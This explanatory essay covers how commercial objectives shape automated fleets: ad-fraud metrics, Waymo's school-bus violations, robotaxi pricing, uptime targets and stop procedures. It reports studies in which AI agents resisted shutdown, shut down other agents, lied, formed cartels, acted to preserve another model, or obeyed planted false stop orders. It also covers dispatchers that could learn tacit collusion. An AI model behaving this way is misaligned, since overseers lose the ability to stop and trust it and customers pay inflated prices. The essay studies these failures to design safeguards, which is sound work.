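If a suspicious ad still wins, the deduction raises its price, just as the penalty did. That extra money shouldn't count towards anyone's revenue target, or the people who set the penalty will have a reason to keep it mild. The money could go into a fund for victims instead.

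Some protections work better as hard rules. Advertisers should have to pass an identity check before an ad runs, at least for investments and health products. In Meta's tests, verification cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it, which helps but leaves most of them running. The rule should apply in every country, since the Taiwanese ads moved elsewhere. Big spenders should get no more strikes than small ones. An ad-writing tool also shouldn't add factual claims that the advertiser hasn't supplied, and software outside the model should check this, because the instruction to be truthful helped little in El and Zou's experiment.

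Managers have a legitimate reason to limit enforcement, because wrongful bans hurt honest businesses. But they should limit the number of wrongful bans rather than the revenue lost, because a revenue limit protects the scams that pay the platform the most.

The platform also needs counter-metrics, which are quantities that get worse when someone games the main objective. These are easy to game too, as Goodhart's law would suggest. According to Reuters, Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching its public ad library for scams, so staff ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. The searches soon turned up almost nothing. Stone said this wasn't misleading because the ads also disappeared from the platform. They did, but that is little evidence about scams that didn't match those search terms.

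It would be better to have people review a random sample of the ads that users saw, in every country, without telling the enforcement team which ads are in the sample. The platform should also track the share of valid user reports it rejects and the revenue from advertisers it later bans. If these figures rise along with revenue, some of the revenue growth is probably coming from fraud.

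## Setting the goal of a robotaxi fleet

A robotaxi company has to set at least two goals, one for the driving software and one for the dispatch software, which also sets fares. A financial goal is dangerous in the driving software because it puts people at risk, including pedestrians who aren't customers. In the dispatch software, it mostly affects prices and waiting times, so the company can leave many more decisions to the software.

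### What the driving software weighs

Many times a second, driving software compares possible paths for the next few seconds. A simple version gives each path a cost and picks the lowest:

cost = a × seconds of delay + c × harshness of braking + h × chance of a collision

Engineers choose the weights a, c and h. Suppose a car has stopped for a school bus with its stop arm out, a is 1 and h is 1,000,000. Waiting for the children to board takes 20 seconds and costs 20. Driving past carries a 1 in 20,000 chance of a collision and costs 50, so the car waits. Two quite different changes would make it go:

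| Change | Cost of waiting | Cost of going | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 50 | Waits |
| Engineers triple the weight on delay | 60 | 50 | Goes |
| The software wrongly registers the car as blocking the bus, which adds 40 | 60 | 50 | Goes |
| Engineers triple the weight but forbid passing an extended stop arm | 60 | Not allowed | Waits |

A video of the car passing the bus would look the same whether the cause was a choice about the objective or a defect, and a fixed rule prevents it in either case.

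Revenue can influence how a robotaxi drives through the weight given to delay, because a car that finishes one ride sooner can start another. If a car brings in $15 an hour, a 20-second wait costs the company about 8 cents. But saving 20 seconds on each of Waymo's half a million weekly rides would free nearly 2,800 hours of car time, worth about $42,000 a week. Choosing software releases by average trip time would have the same effect as raising the weight. The software may not have an explicit weight to inspect. Waymo says it combines separate modules with end-to-end learning, in which one model turns sensor data into driving decisions, according to The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026).

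### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo's cars used to let almost anyone go first. By late 2025, people in San Francisco were describing cars that started quickly at four-way stops and changed lanes without signaling, and police in nearby San Bruno had pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, who said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this "was really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco".

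Ludwick also said cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A Waymo will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as most people would. Both reasons are believable, since a car that never takes its turn holds up other drivers and its own passengers. But the remark about scaling up is the closest Waymo has come in public to linking its driving style to growth. Ludwick mentioned no target for rides or revenue, and said the company designs its software to respect the rules of the road.

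### The school buses

In all 50 US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo failing to do so. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it past the stop arm. The agency opened an investigation in October.

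The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses' stop arms, documented 19 violations that autumn. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) describes one in which a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Public schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

Waymo explained the problem in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car waiting at a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way. Waymo found the problem in October and sent a fix to every affected car between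 November 5 and 17. The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 about its software update. Some of those cars may not have had it yet, because Waymo was still sending it out. On November 20, the district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo refused. It believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

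By the middle of January, the number of cases in Austin had reached 24. One of the new cases had a different cause, in that the car's software was cautious and a person overrode it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo with nobody aboard stopped for a bus on January 12 and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

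On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix for school bus safety violations was adequate and why the violations continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) explains that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said every car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The query may or may not lead to another recall.

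The monthly rate of incidents may have fallen after the fix, even though most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period since the fix includes about nine months of school. If there had been 20 incidents before and 30 after, for example, the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. Waymo's own measure is also incomplete, because a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

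### Waymo's crash record and its critics

Waymo's defence rests largely on its overall record. In late 2025, after about 100 million miles of driving, it reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, thinks it is too early to tell whether they are safer. This is certainly true for deaths, since US traffic kills only about one person per 100 million miles. The advantage in injuries is probably real because it is so large.

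In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, regardless of its average safety. By that standard, a company can't offset its cars' mistakes around school buses with the rear-end collisions they avoid. This standard is reasonable when the situation is common, the law is clear and the car can simply wait.

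Koopman also compares Waymo with Austin's drivers. Waymo's local fleet of about 200 cars had 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly 1 per 100 cars driven by people. But a robotaxi is on the road for most of the day. According to NHTSA, Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. With 3,000 cars, that is around 650 miles each, perhaps three times as far as an ordinary American car. Per mile, then, Waymo's violation rate is about four times the human rate, not twelve. That is still bad, and it is hard to reconcile with Waymo's claim that it outperforms people around school buses.

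Another of Koopman's comparisons is weaker. He concludes that people are more trainable than robotaxis from the district's finding that about 98% of drivers who received a violation didn't receive a second one that semester. But if cameras catch only 1% of cars in a semester, hardly anyone would be caught twice even if fines didn't change how people drove.

### Whether a commercial target caused the violations

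No public evidence links the school-bus violations to a commercial target. The recall filing describes a prediction error combined with a badly ordered priority, and a car with no commercial target could have had both. The priority concerned the bus's progress rather than the car's. The remote assistant's mistake can also be explained without a commercial target.

Waymo's account may be incomplete. Koopman points out that in many of the videos the car never visibly stopped or even slowed, which doesn't match a car that stops and then moves off to clear the way. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suspects that Waymo has been relying more on end-to-end learning, and told The Verge that the incidents have "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture". Software that learns from human driving could pick up bad habits along with the assertive ones. Her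 explanation is plausible, but she and Koopman are both guessing about software they haven't seen. Investigators can ask for Waymo's logs and the test results behind each release, which would settle the question.

The refusal to pause is a better place to look for a commercial motive, because people at Waymo knew about the violations when they made that decision. Koopman considers it a clear case of putting operations before safety. In an earlier essay, *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman complained that companies were too busy with performance targets and progress towards profit to take the disruption they cause seriously. That is an opinion about the industry, not evidence of what Waymo's managers were thinking. Waymo said it refused because it disagreed with the district about the risk.

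Waymo would have lost little money by pausing. At 18 rides per car per day, about Waymo's recent average, 200 cars give 3,600 rides. The district's demand covered about a third of the day, so Waymo would have lost around 1,200 rides, or $24,000 per school day at $20 a ride. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo has recently been losing about $22 million a day. If Waymo had a commercial motive, it was probably to avoid setting a precedent just before opening in many new cities.

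Waymo could also have made a much narrower change. Koopman suggests routing cars away from bus stops at their scheduled times, or treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights appear to show. The second is a fixed rule like those in the table above. It would sometimes keep a car waiting behind an empty bus, but it would have prevented the January 12 violation if the remote assistant had been unable to override it.

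### Uber's crash in 2018

Comfort can compete with safety too. On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

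The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the crash. It then did nothing for one second, because Uber had programmed a delay called action suppression. False alarms had been a problem, and the delay gave the software time to check a hazard, or the safety driver time to take over, before the car braked hard or swerved. By then, it was too late to avoid the crash. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

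If the car had braked without the delay, it probably would still have hit Herzberg, but she might well have survived. At 40 mph, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over that whole distance would have cut the impact speed to about 10 mph. Real brakes take time to build up pressure, and a lag of 0.3 seconds raises this to just over 20 mph. The car actually hit her at 39 mph.

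Business Insider reported later in 2018 that Uber's engineers were preparing a demonstration ride for the company's new chief executive, and that managers had asked them to keep "bad experiences" to one per ride. If so, the engineers had a target for smoothness, and the easiest way to meet it was to make the car brake less. The NTSB named the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, as the probable cause of the crash. It also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly and supervising its drivers badly, but it did not attribute the crash to a smoothness target.

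The crash therefore had several causes, and fares weren't among them, since this was a test car. But a company with paying passengers has even more reason to want a smooth ride. Needless hard braking is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. The remedy is to reduce false alarms and to give comfort no weight once a collision is likely. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

### Fares and idle cars

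In the dispatcher, revenue is usually part of the objective from the start. Take a company that is alone in its city. If the fare is p dollars, people want 200 − 5p rides an hour. Each ride costs $8 to provide, and the cars can give at most 150 rides an hour. The fare depends on what the company tells the dispatcher to increase:

| Objective | Fare | Rides per hour | Profit per hour | Ride slots idle | Riders' gain |
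|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use every car | $10 | 150 | $300 | 0 | $2,250 |
| Revenue | $20 | 100 | $1,200 | 50 | $1,000 |
| Profit | $24 | 80 | $1,280 | 70 | $640 |

In the profit row, the dispatcher maximises (p − 8) × (200 − 5p), which peaks at p = 24. The last column is the total difference between what riders were willing to pay and what they paid.

With a profit goal, nearly half of the capacity sits idle, while 70 people an hour who would have paid more than the cost of providing their ride don't get one. This happens without any malfunction or any agent gaming its objective. Compared with the $10 fare, the company gains $980 an hour and riders lose $1,610.

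The $10 fare may not be sustainable, because the $8 doesn't include the cost of owning the cars. If owning the fleet costs $600 an hour, filling every car at that fare loses $300 an hour. But the company would break even at a fare of about $12.35, so its costs don't explain a fare of $24. In the long run, it would probably sell some of the idle cars and keep the fare at $24.

### What rivals change

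Suppose a second company enters the market with its own 150 ride slots an hour, and riders take whichever car is cheaper. If both charge $24, each gives 40 rides and earns $640. If one cuts its fare to $23, it gets all 85 riders and earns $1,275. Each company has the same incentive to undercut the other, so the fare falls until it is close to the $8 cost, unless the two dispatchers learn to collude tacitly, as pricing programs have in simulations.

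Companies with small fleets compete much less on price. If each company can give only 75 rides an hour, the fare won't stay at $10. A company that raises its fare to $16.50 loses some riders, but its rival is already full and can't take them all. The company still gives about 42 rides an hour, and its hourly profit rises from $150 to around $360. So a city that licenses two robotaxi companies but caps their fleets tightly shouldn't expect low fares.

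The companies might also compete by deciding how many cars to send out, with fares adjusting so that those cars are full. Each then does best by offering about 53 rides an hour, and the fare settles near $18.70. Each holds back about 22 of its 75 slots without any agreement or threat of retaliation. Human-driven taxis, buses and private cars also limit what a robotaxi company can charge, because riders can switch to them when the fare rises.

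### Drivers who went offline together

Human drivers have already found that holding back cars raises fares. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported on Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport. Just before a flight landed, they all switched off their apps for a minute or two. The pricing software registered a shortage and added a surcharge, and the drivers logged back on to collect it. They thought the companies were paying them too little, a motive that a robotaxi doesn't have.

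In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), Schröder, Storch and colleagues modelled when drivers gain by going offline together, then looked for the resulting price spikes in data from 137 places in 59 cities. Several places had spikes similar to those at Reagan National. Price data can't show who logged off or why, so this is only indirect evidence that the practice had spread.

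In the example above, if 70 of the 150 ride slots disappear, a dispatcher that sets the fare to fill the remaining cars will charge $24. Drivers would find this hard to organise because dozens of them have to log off at the same moment, and each could earn more by staying online while the others log off. A company that owns all the cars has neither problem. Its dispatcher can leave 70 slots empty every hour, and a learning program with a profit goal could learn to do this without anyone suggesting it.

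There is no public evidence that a robotaxi company holds back cars to raise fares. Idle or empty cars are weak evidence by themselves, since every fleet has spare cars at 4 a.m. and Waymo's empty miles have several innocent explanations. Stronger evidence would be charged, working cars parked a few minutes away from riders being quoted a surcharge.

### A maximum wait and a fare rule

Instead of a profit goal, the company or a city could give the dispatcher fixed service requirements, such as a maximum wait and a rule for fares. Either requirement is weak without the other. A maximum wait of eight minutes is easiest to meet at a $24 fare, because with 70 slots idle a car is nearly always nearby. A low fare without a maximum wait lets the dispatcher neglect districts where rides are less profitable. The maximum wait should therefore apply to each district separately and to everyone who asks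 for a ride, including those who give up.

With a fixed fare of $13, the company in the example gives 135 rides an hour and makes $675, enough to cover the $600 cost of its cars. Riders gain about $1,820, nearly three times as much as under the profit goal.

Suppose demand jumps when a concert ends, and people want 300 − 5p rides at a fare of p dollars. At $13, there are 235 requests for 150 slots, so the dispatcher can't keep to the maximum wait. A fare of $30 would reduce requests to 150. A fleet maximizing profit would charge $34, leaving 20 slots idle despite the high demand.

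A better rule would let the fare rise above $13 only when every car is busy, and only enough to match requests to cars. That would allow a $30 fare after the concert but not a $34 one. It would also remove the reward for holding cars back, as long as parked cars count as available. The company could still evade the rule by listing working cars as under repair. Counting cars under repair as available would prevent this, but the company could then lose its surcharge by taking a faulty car off the road. The rule should therefore exempt cars with a recorded fault, and someone outside the dispatcher's team should check the records.

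## Setting uptime targets without penalising stops

An uptime target gives everyone who has to meet it a reason to avoid stopping the fleet, even when a stop would prevent harm. A target of 99.9% allows 8.76 hours out of service a year.

| Target | Time out of service allowed per year | 20-minute stops that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87.6 hours | 262 |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 26 |
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 2 |

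Repairs and software updates also count towards the downtime allowance. If they take 6 hours a year, a 99.9% target leaves time for eight precautionary stops. When the possible harm is serious, stopping makes sense even if nine alarms in ten are false. At that rate, eight stops a year would respond to fewer than one real danger on average.

With an annual target, the consequences of a stop also depend on the date. A stop that has no consequences for the manager in January, when the year's downtime allowance is unused, would mean missing the target and perhaps losing a bonus in November, when only ten minutes are left.

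### Leaving safety stops out of the count

The simplest fix is to remove safety stops from the calculation:

uptime = hours in service / (total hours − hours of safety stops)

Suppose a fleet spends 6 hours on repairs and 5 hours on safety stops in a year. If all 11 hours count as downtime, its uptime is 99.87% and it misses a 99.9% target. Exempting the safety stops raises its uptime to 99.93%, so it meets the target and nobody is penalised for stopping.

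The exemption is easy to abuse. Suppose another fleet breaks down for 12 hours and makes no safety stops, so its uptime is 99.86%. If the manager records 4 of those hours as safety stops, the figure rises to 99.91% and the fleet passes. The operator should exempt a stop only if it has a recorded trigger, such as a sensor reading or an order from a named person. Someone with no stake in uptime should check a sample of these records. Reporting uptime with and without the exemption also helps, because a growing gap between the two figures means either that the fleet is facing more danger or that the manager is recording more breakdowns as safety stops.

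Exempting stops from uptime doesn't make up for the lost revenue. If a car earns $15 an hour and the agent is scored on revenue, every stop still lowers its score. The operator could credit the agent for that revenue, but the credit has to match what the car would have earned in that hour. A flat $15 would reward the agent for stopping in a quiet hour worth $5. A credit that exactly matches the lost revenue gives the agent no reason to avoid or request a stop.

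### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent would do better by letting a person stop it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or stop it. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, and the person knows which it is:

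| Agent's choice | Good action (80%) | Bad action (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is worth 6 more than acting, because it avoids a loss of 30 one time in five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version. If the agent values what the person values, and the person always chooses correctly, then:

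gain from waiting = the smaller of (average benefit × chance of benefit) and (average loss × chance of loss)

Here those are 8 and 6, so the gain is 6. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks both outcomes are possible.

A revenue goal reverses the result. Suppose the action always brings in 10 of revenue, and the bad version also does 40 of harm to someone else. An agent that counts only revenue values acting at 10 and deferring to the person at 8. It loses 2 by deferring because the person will stop it one time in five.

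The theorem also requires a person who is always right. If the person makes the wrong choice a fifth of the time, waiting is still worth 5.2, and it remains better than acting until the error rate reaches about 43%. But a more confident agent gains less by waiting for a fallible person. If the agent puts the chance of a bad outcome at 1%, waiting is better only if the person errs less than about 3% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. A more realistic example of a fallible person is the remote assistant who gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus.

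Making an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies isn't a solution. In the paper's simulations, such an agent was easier to stop but produced less value, and the loss was bigger when it had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that the original paper treats the person as an irrational player and relies on unrealistic assumptions about the agent's beliefs and the person's errors. This objection affects the results about fallible people more than the main theorem, which assumes a rational person and holds for any beliefs the agent might have. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person is the agent's only source of information in their model. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, use those sources to find out the answer and then decide.

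Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about agents that receive a clear request to stop. Such a request is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about people's preferences should become more willing to stop. Thorstad argues that expecting catastrophic resistance requires assuming that agents are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. This is a fair challenge to theories about AI in general, but a reinforcement learner whose only goal is revenue fits that assumption by design. A language model agent also has habits from its training, which may or may not be stronger than the revenue goal.

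An operator can use the game to check an objective by taking a case where the agent is about to do harm and working out how a stop would change its score. If the score would fall, the agent has a reason to avoid the stop.

### Learning to avoid the person with the switch

Even an agent with no model of its off switch can learn to avoid it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to prevent this. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if people's interruptions during training don't change the policy it eventually learns.

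Suppose a delivery robot can take Street A, worth 10, or Street B, worth 8. On Street A, a supervisor turns it back half the time, and it then earns nothing. A learning algorithm called Sarsa updates its estimates using the action that actually came next, so it values Street A at 5 and switches to Street B, which means the robot has learned to avoid supervision. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, so it values Street A at 10 and keeps choosing it however often the supervisor turns the robot back.

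Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a simple change. But the training data must record the interruption as an action that someone forced on the robot. If the log shows only that Street A paid nothing half of the time, Q-learning will also value that street at about 5. An uptime penalty given as an ordinary low reward causes the same problem.

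Agents in a fleet can learn from each other's interruptions as well as their own. If a thousand robots share their experience, a supervisor who stops robots on one street could teach all of them to avoid that street. The original definition of safe interruptibility doesn't extend naturally to groups, a problem that *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addresses.

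Another approach is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues in small grid games, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game longer. In an example with games of two or five moves, an ordinary agent presses the button to reach more coins, while a neutral agent is equally likely to choose either length. Thorstad objects that there is no limit to how many coins the neutral agent can miss this way. The objection probably matters less for an agent that runs a taxi or a shop, because the operator can set the working hours rather than leave the choice to the agent.

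### Do agents act to keep running?

Some operators write instructions that make an agent's survival depend on its performance. In its prompt for Vending-Bench Arena, quoted in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Andon Labs tells agents that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating". Agents in the Arena lied and formed cartels, but Anthropic reports no results from games without the threat, so its effect can't be separated from that of the profit goal. The meme-publishing test described earlier is better evidence, because the same models made more harmful choices when their survival was at stake than when it wasn't. An operator has little reason to include such a threat when the agent already has a profit goal.

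Anthropic also found agents ending each other's work without any such instruction. While monitoring internal use of its Claude Mythos 5 model, it saw one case in which a faulty set-up had put several agents working on maths problems in the same workspace, where they shared files and a limit on requests. Many of them shut down others and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Anthropic calls this behaviour very rare, and it made up less than 0.01% of the monitored activity.

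Removing the other agents in that case looks like self-preservation, but it also freed resources for the maths. Pilot users of the same model complained that it sometimes stopped complex work too early, which doesn't suggest a general drive to keep running. Whatever the motive, giving each agent its own workspace and request limit would have removed the conflict.

The shutdown experiments have the same ambiguity. Thorstad discusses one in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

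A follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind supports the explanation that the models were trying to finish their task. Three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. They also stopped when they learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased their resistance if they were protecting themselves.

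In the largest recent test, reported in *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a stop order into records of unfinished programming work and observed what the agent did next. Seven models each faced six kinds of order at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials. The agents could check a signature to confirm that the order came from the real operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one programming benchmark, 3.6% on another, Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

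In smaller tests on Terminal-Bench 2, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. They also planted false stop orders in the files that agents read, where the right response was to carry on:

| Model | Ignored real order, signature available | Ignored real order, no signature | Obeyed false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
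| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

An agent that ignores an unsigned stop order may just be wary of fake orders. Claude Fable 5 ignored 23% of real stop orders when it couldn't verify them and none when it could. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all real orders but also most of the false ones, so anyone who could get text to it could halt a fleet that ran on it.

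The reasons agents gave for not complying mostly concerned the work or the order. On Terminal-Bench 2, agents called the order suspicious in 39% of non-compliant responses, put the task first in 22% and said the work was nearly finished in 5%. Some agents treated a warning about their computing budget as a reason to hurry. In the developers' sessions, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the agent had verified the order's signature and confirmed that the order was real. The non-compliance rates for those sessions slightly overstate resistance, because in almost a fifth of the non-compliant responses the agent agreed to stop but chose the wrong command. Stated reasons also don't prove what caused the behavior, and many responses gave none.

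One result doesn't fit well with the explanation that models resist shutdown in order to finish their tasks. Fortune (2026) reports a working paper from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models were given a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. All seven defied their instructions and acted to preserve the other model, so finishing the task can't have been their motive.

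*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and rates the evidence as weakly positive. In one study, 16 models faced a crisis in which a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. According to the review, such a design may measure problem-solving as much as self-preservation.

For most agents, then, the evidence better supports finishing the task than a wish to survive as the explanation for resisting shutdown. But an uptime target makes staying in service part of the task, so it gives an agent a reason to resist a stop even if the agent has no wish to survive. None of these shutdown experiments gave agents an uptime target, so the rates of resistance in a commercial fleet could be higher or lower.

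### When stopping blocked the streets

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the road. Fortune (2025) describes some that stopped abruptly at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

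Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power outage, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It resumed service on the afternoon of December 21, according to Friedman's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

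The cars were following a cautious rule that Waymo had written when its fleet was smaller. Such a rule fails when cars send requests faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends 250 requests an hour, but in a power cut each car asks twice an hour, for a total of 2,000. After an hour, 800 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 40 minutes.

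In the off-switch game, waiting carries no penalty and a switched-off agent does no harm, but neither is true of a taxi stopped in an intersection. If each minute in the road lowers the payoff by 0.5 on the game's scale, 12 minutes of waiting cancels the gain of 6 from asking a person.

The danger would be greater in a disaster. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. A comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets may require moving particular cars first. Software that treats each car separately can't easily plan that order.

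Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This is sensible, but it removes a human check and raises uptime. Waymo should judge the change by how often the cars make mistakes at dark signals, rather than by how many requests for human checks it avoids.

### A procedure for stopping and restarting

Any safety staff on duty should be able to stop the fleet without asking anyone responsible for revenue or uptime. Automatic triggers should be able to stop it too, and each agent should be free to stop itself. Police, schools and other outsiders need a phone line to someone with the same authority.

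Software outside the agents should enforce the stop by cutting off their access to payments or orders, or their ability to start a new trip. The operator can tell the agents what is happening in a signed message, but the stop shouldn't depend on their agreement. It also shouldn't depend on another AI agent, given the Berkeley and Santa Cruz results. The operator should watch for agents that carry on, because most non-compliant agents in Biyani and colleagues' benchmark tests kept issuing commands without formally refusing or postponing the stop.

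The amount of evidence needed for a stop should depend on the stop's cost and the harm it might prevent. If 4,000 cars each earn $15 an hour, a three-hour halt loses $180,000. If blocked streets cost other people another $200,000, the total is $380,000. For a suspected fault that could do $10 million of harm, the halt is worthwhile once the probability of that harm exceeds 3.8%, whatever the effect on uptime. The operator should set these thresholds beforehand, because people tend to ask for more proof while they are losing money. If the fault affects only one situation, such as freeway driving, it may be enough to stop the fleet there.

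The right speed and the right safe state depend on the trade. These are reasonable starting points:

| Fleet | Safe state | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Parked clear of intersections and traffic lanes, with riders able to get out | A few minutes |
| Trading programs | No open orders, and positions unchanged until a person decides | Under a second |
| Pricing programs | The last prices that a person approved | A few minutes |
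| Advertising systems | Suspect ads off, checked ads still running | A few minutes |
| Shop agents | Payments and outgoing emails on hold, refunds still paid by fixed rule | Under an hour |

A robotaxi company also needs either enough remote staff to help every car at once or a rule that cars waiting for help move out of the road on their own. The cars must be able to park safely without a network connection.

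Someone other than the fleet's commercial managers should approve the restart, and no agent should be able to restart itself. The approver needs a written explanation of what caused the stop and evidence that the repair works, and should restart a small part of the fleet first. The stopped time should be exempt from the uptime target until the restart is approved, so that nobody can improve the figures by restarting early.

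## Staying within competition law and assigning responsibility

Competition law limits how a fleet may pursue profit. Whether a high price is legal depends mostly on how the sellers arrived at it. Two petrol station owners who agree to charge $4 a gallon commit a crime in the United States and can go to prison for up to ten years. If they make no agreement but watch each other's signs and both end up at $4, they usually break no law, although drivers pay the same price.

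### Agreements and parallel prices

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Parallel prices alone don't prove an agreement, so US courts look for further evidence, which lawyers call plus factors. One is an exchange of private data between rivals. Another is behavior that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, such as raising rents while apartments stand empty.

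The EU's ban also covers "concerted practices", in which companies have some form of contact and knowingly cooperate without making a full agreement. In a 1993 wood pulp case, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else could plausibly explain them.

In the 1960s, the American lawyer Donald Turner argued that courts had no workable remedy for parallel pricing, because they can't order a company to ignore its rivals' prices. Richard Posner replied that a price rise is in effect an offer, which a rival accepts by matching it. US courts have mostly sided with Turner.

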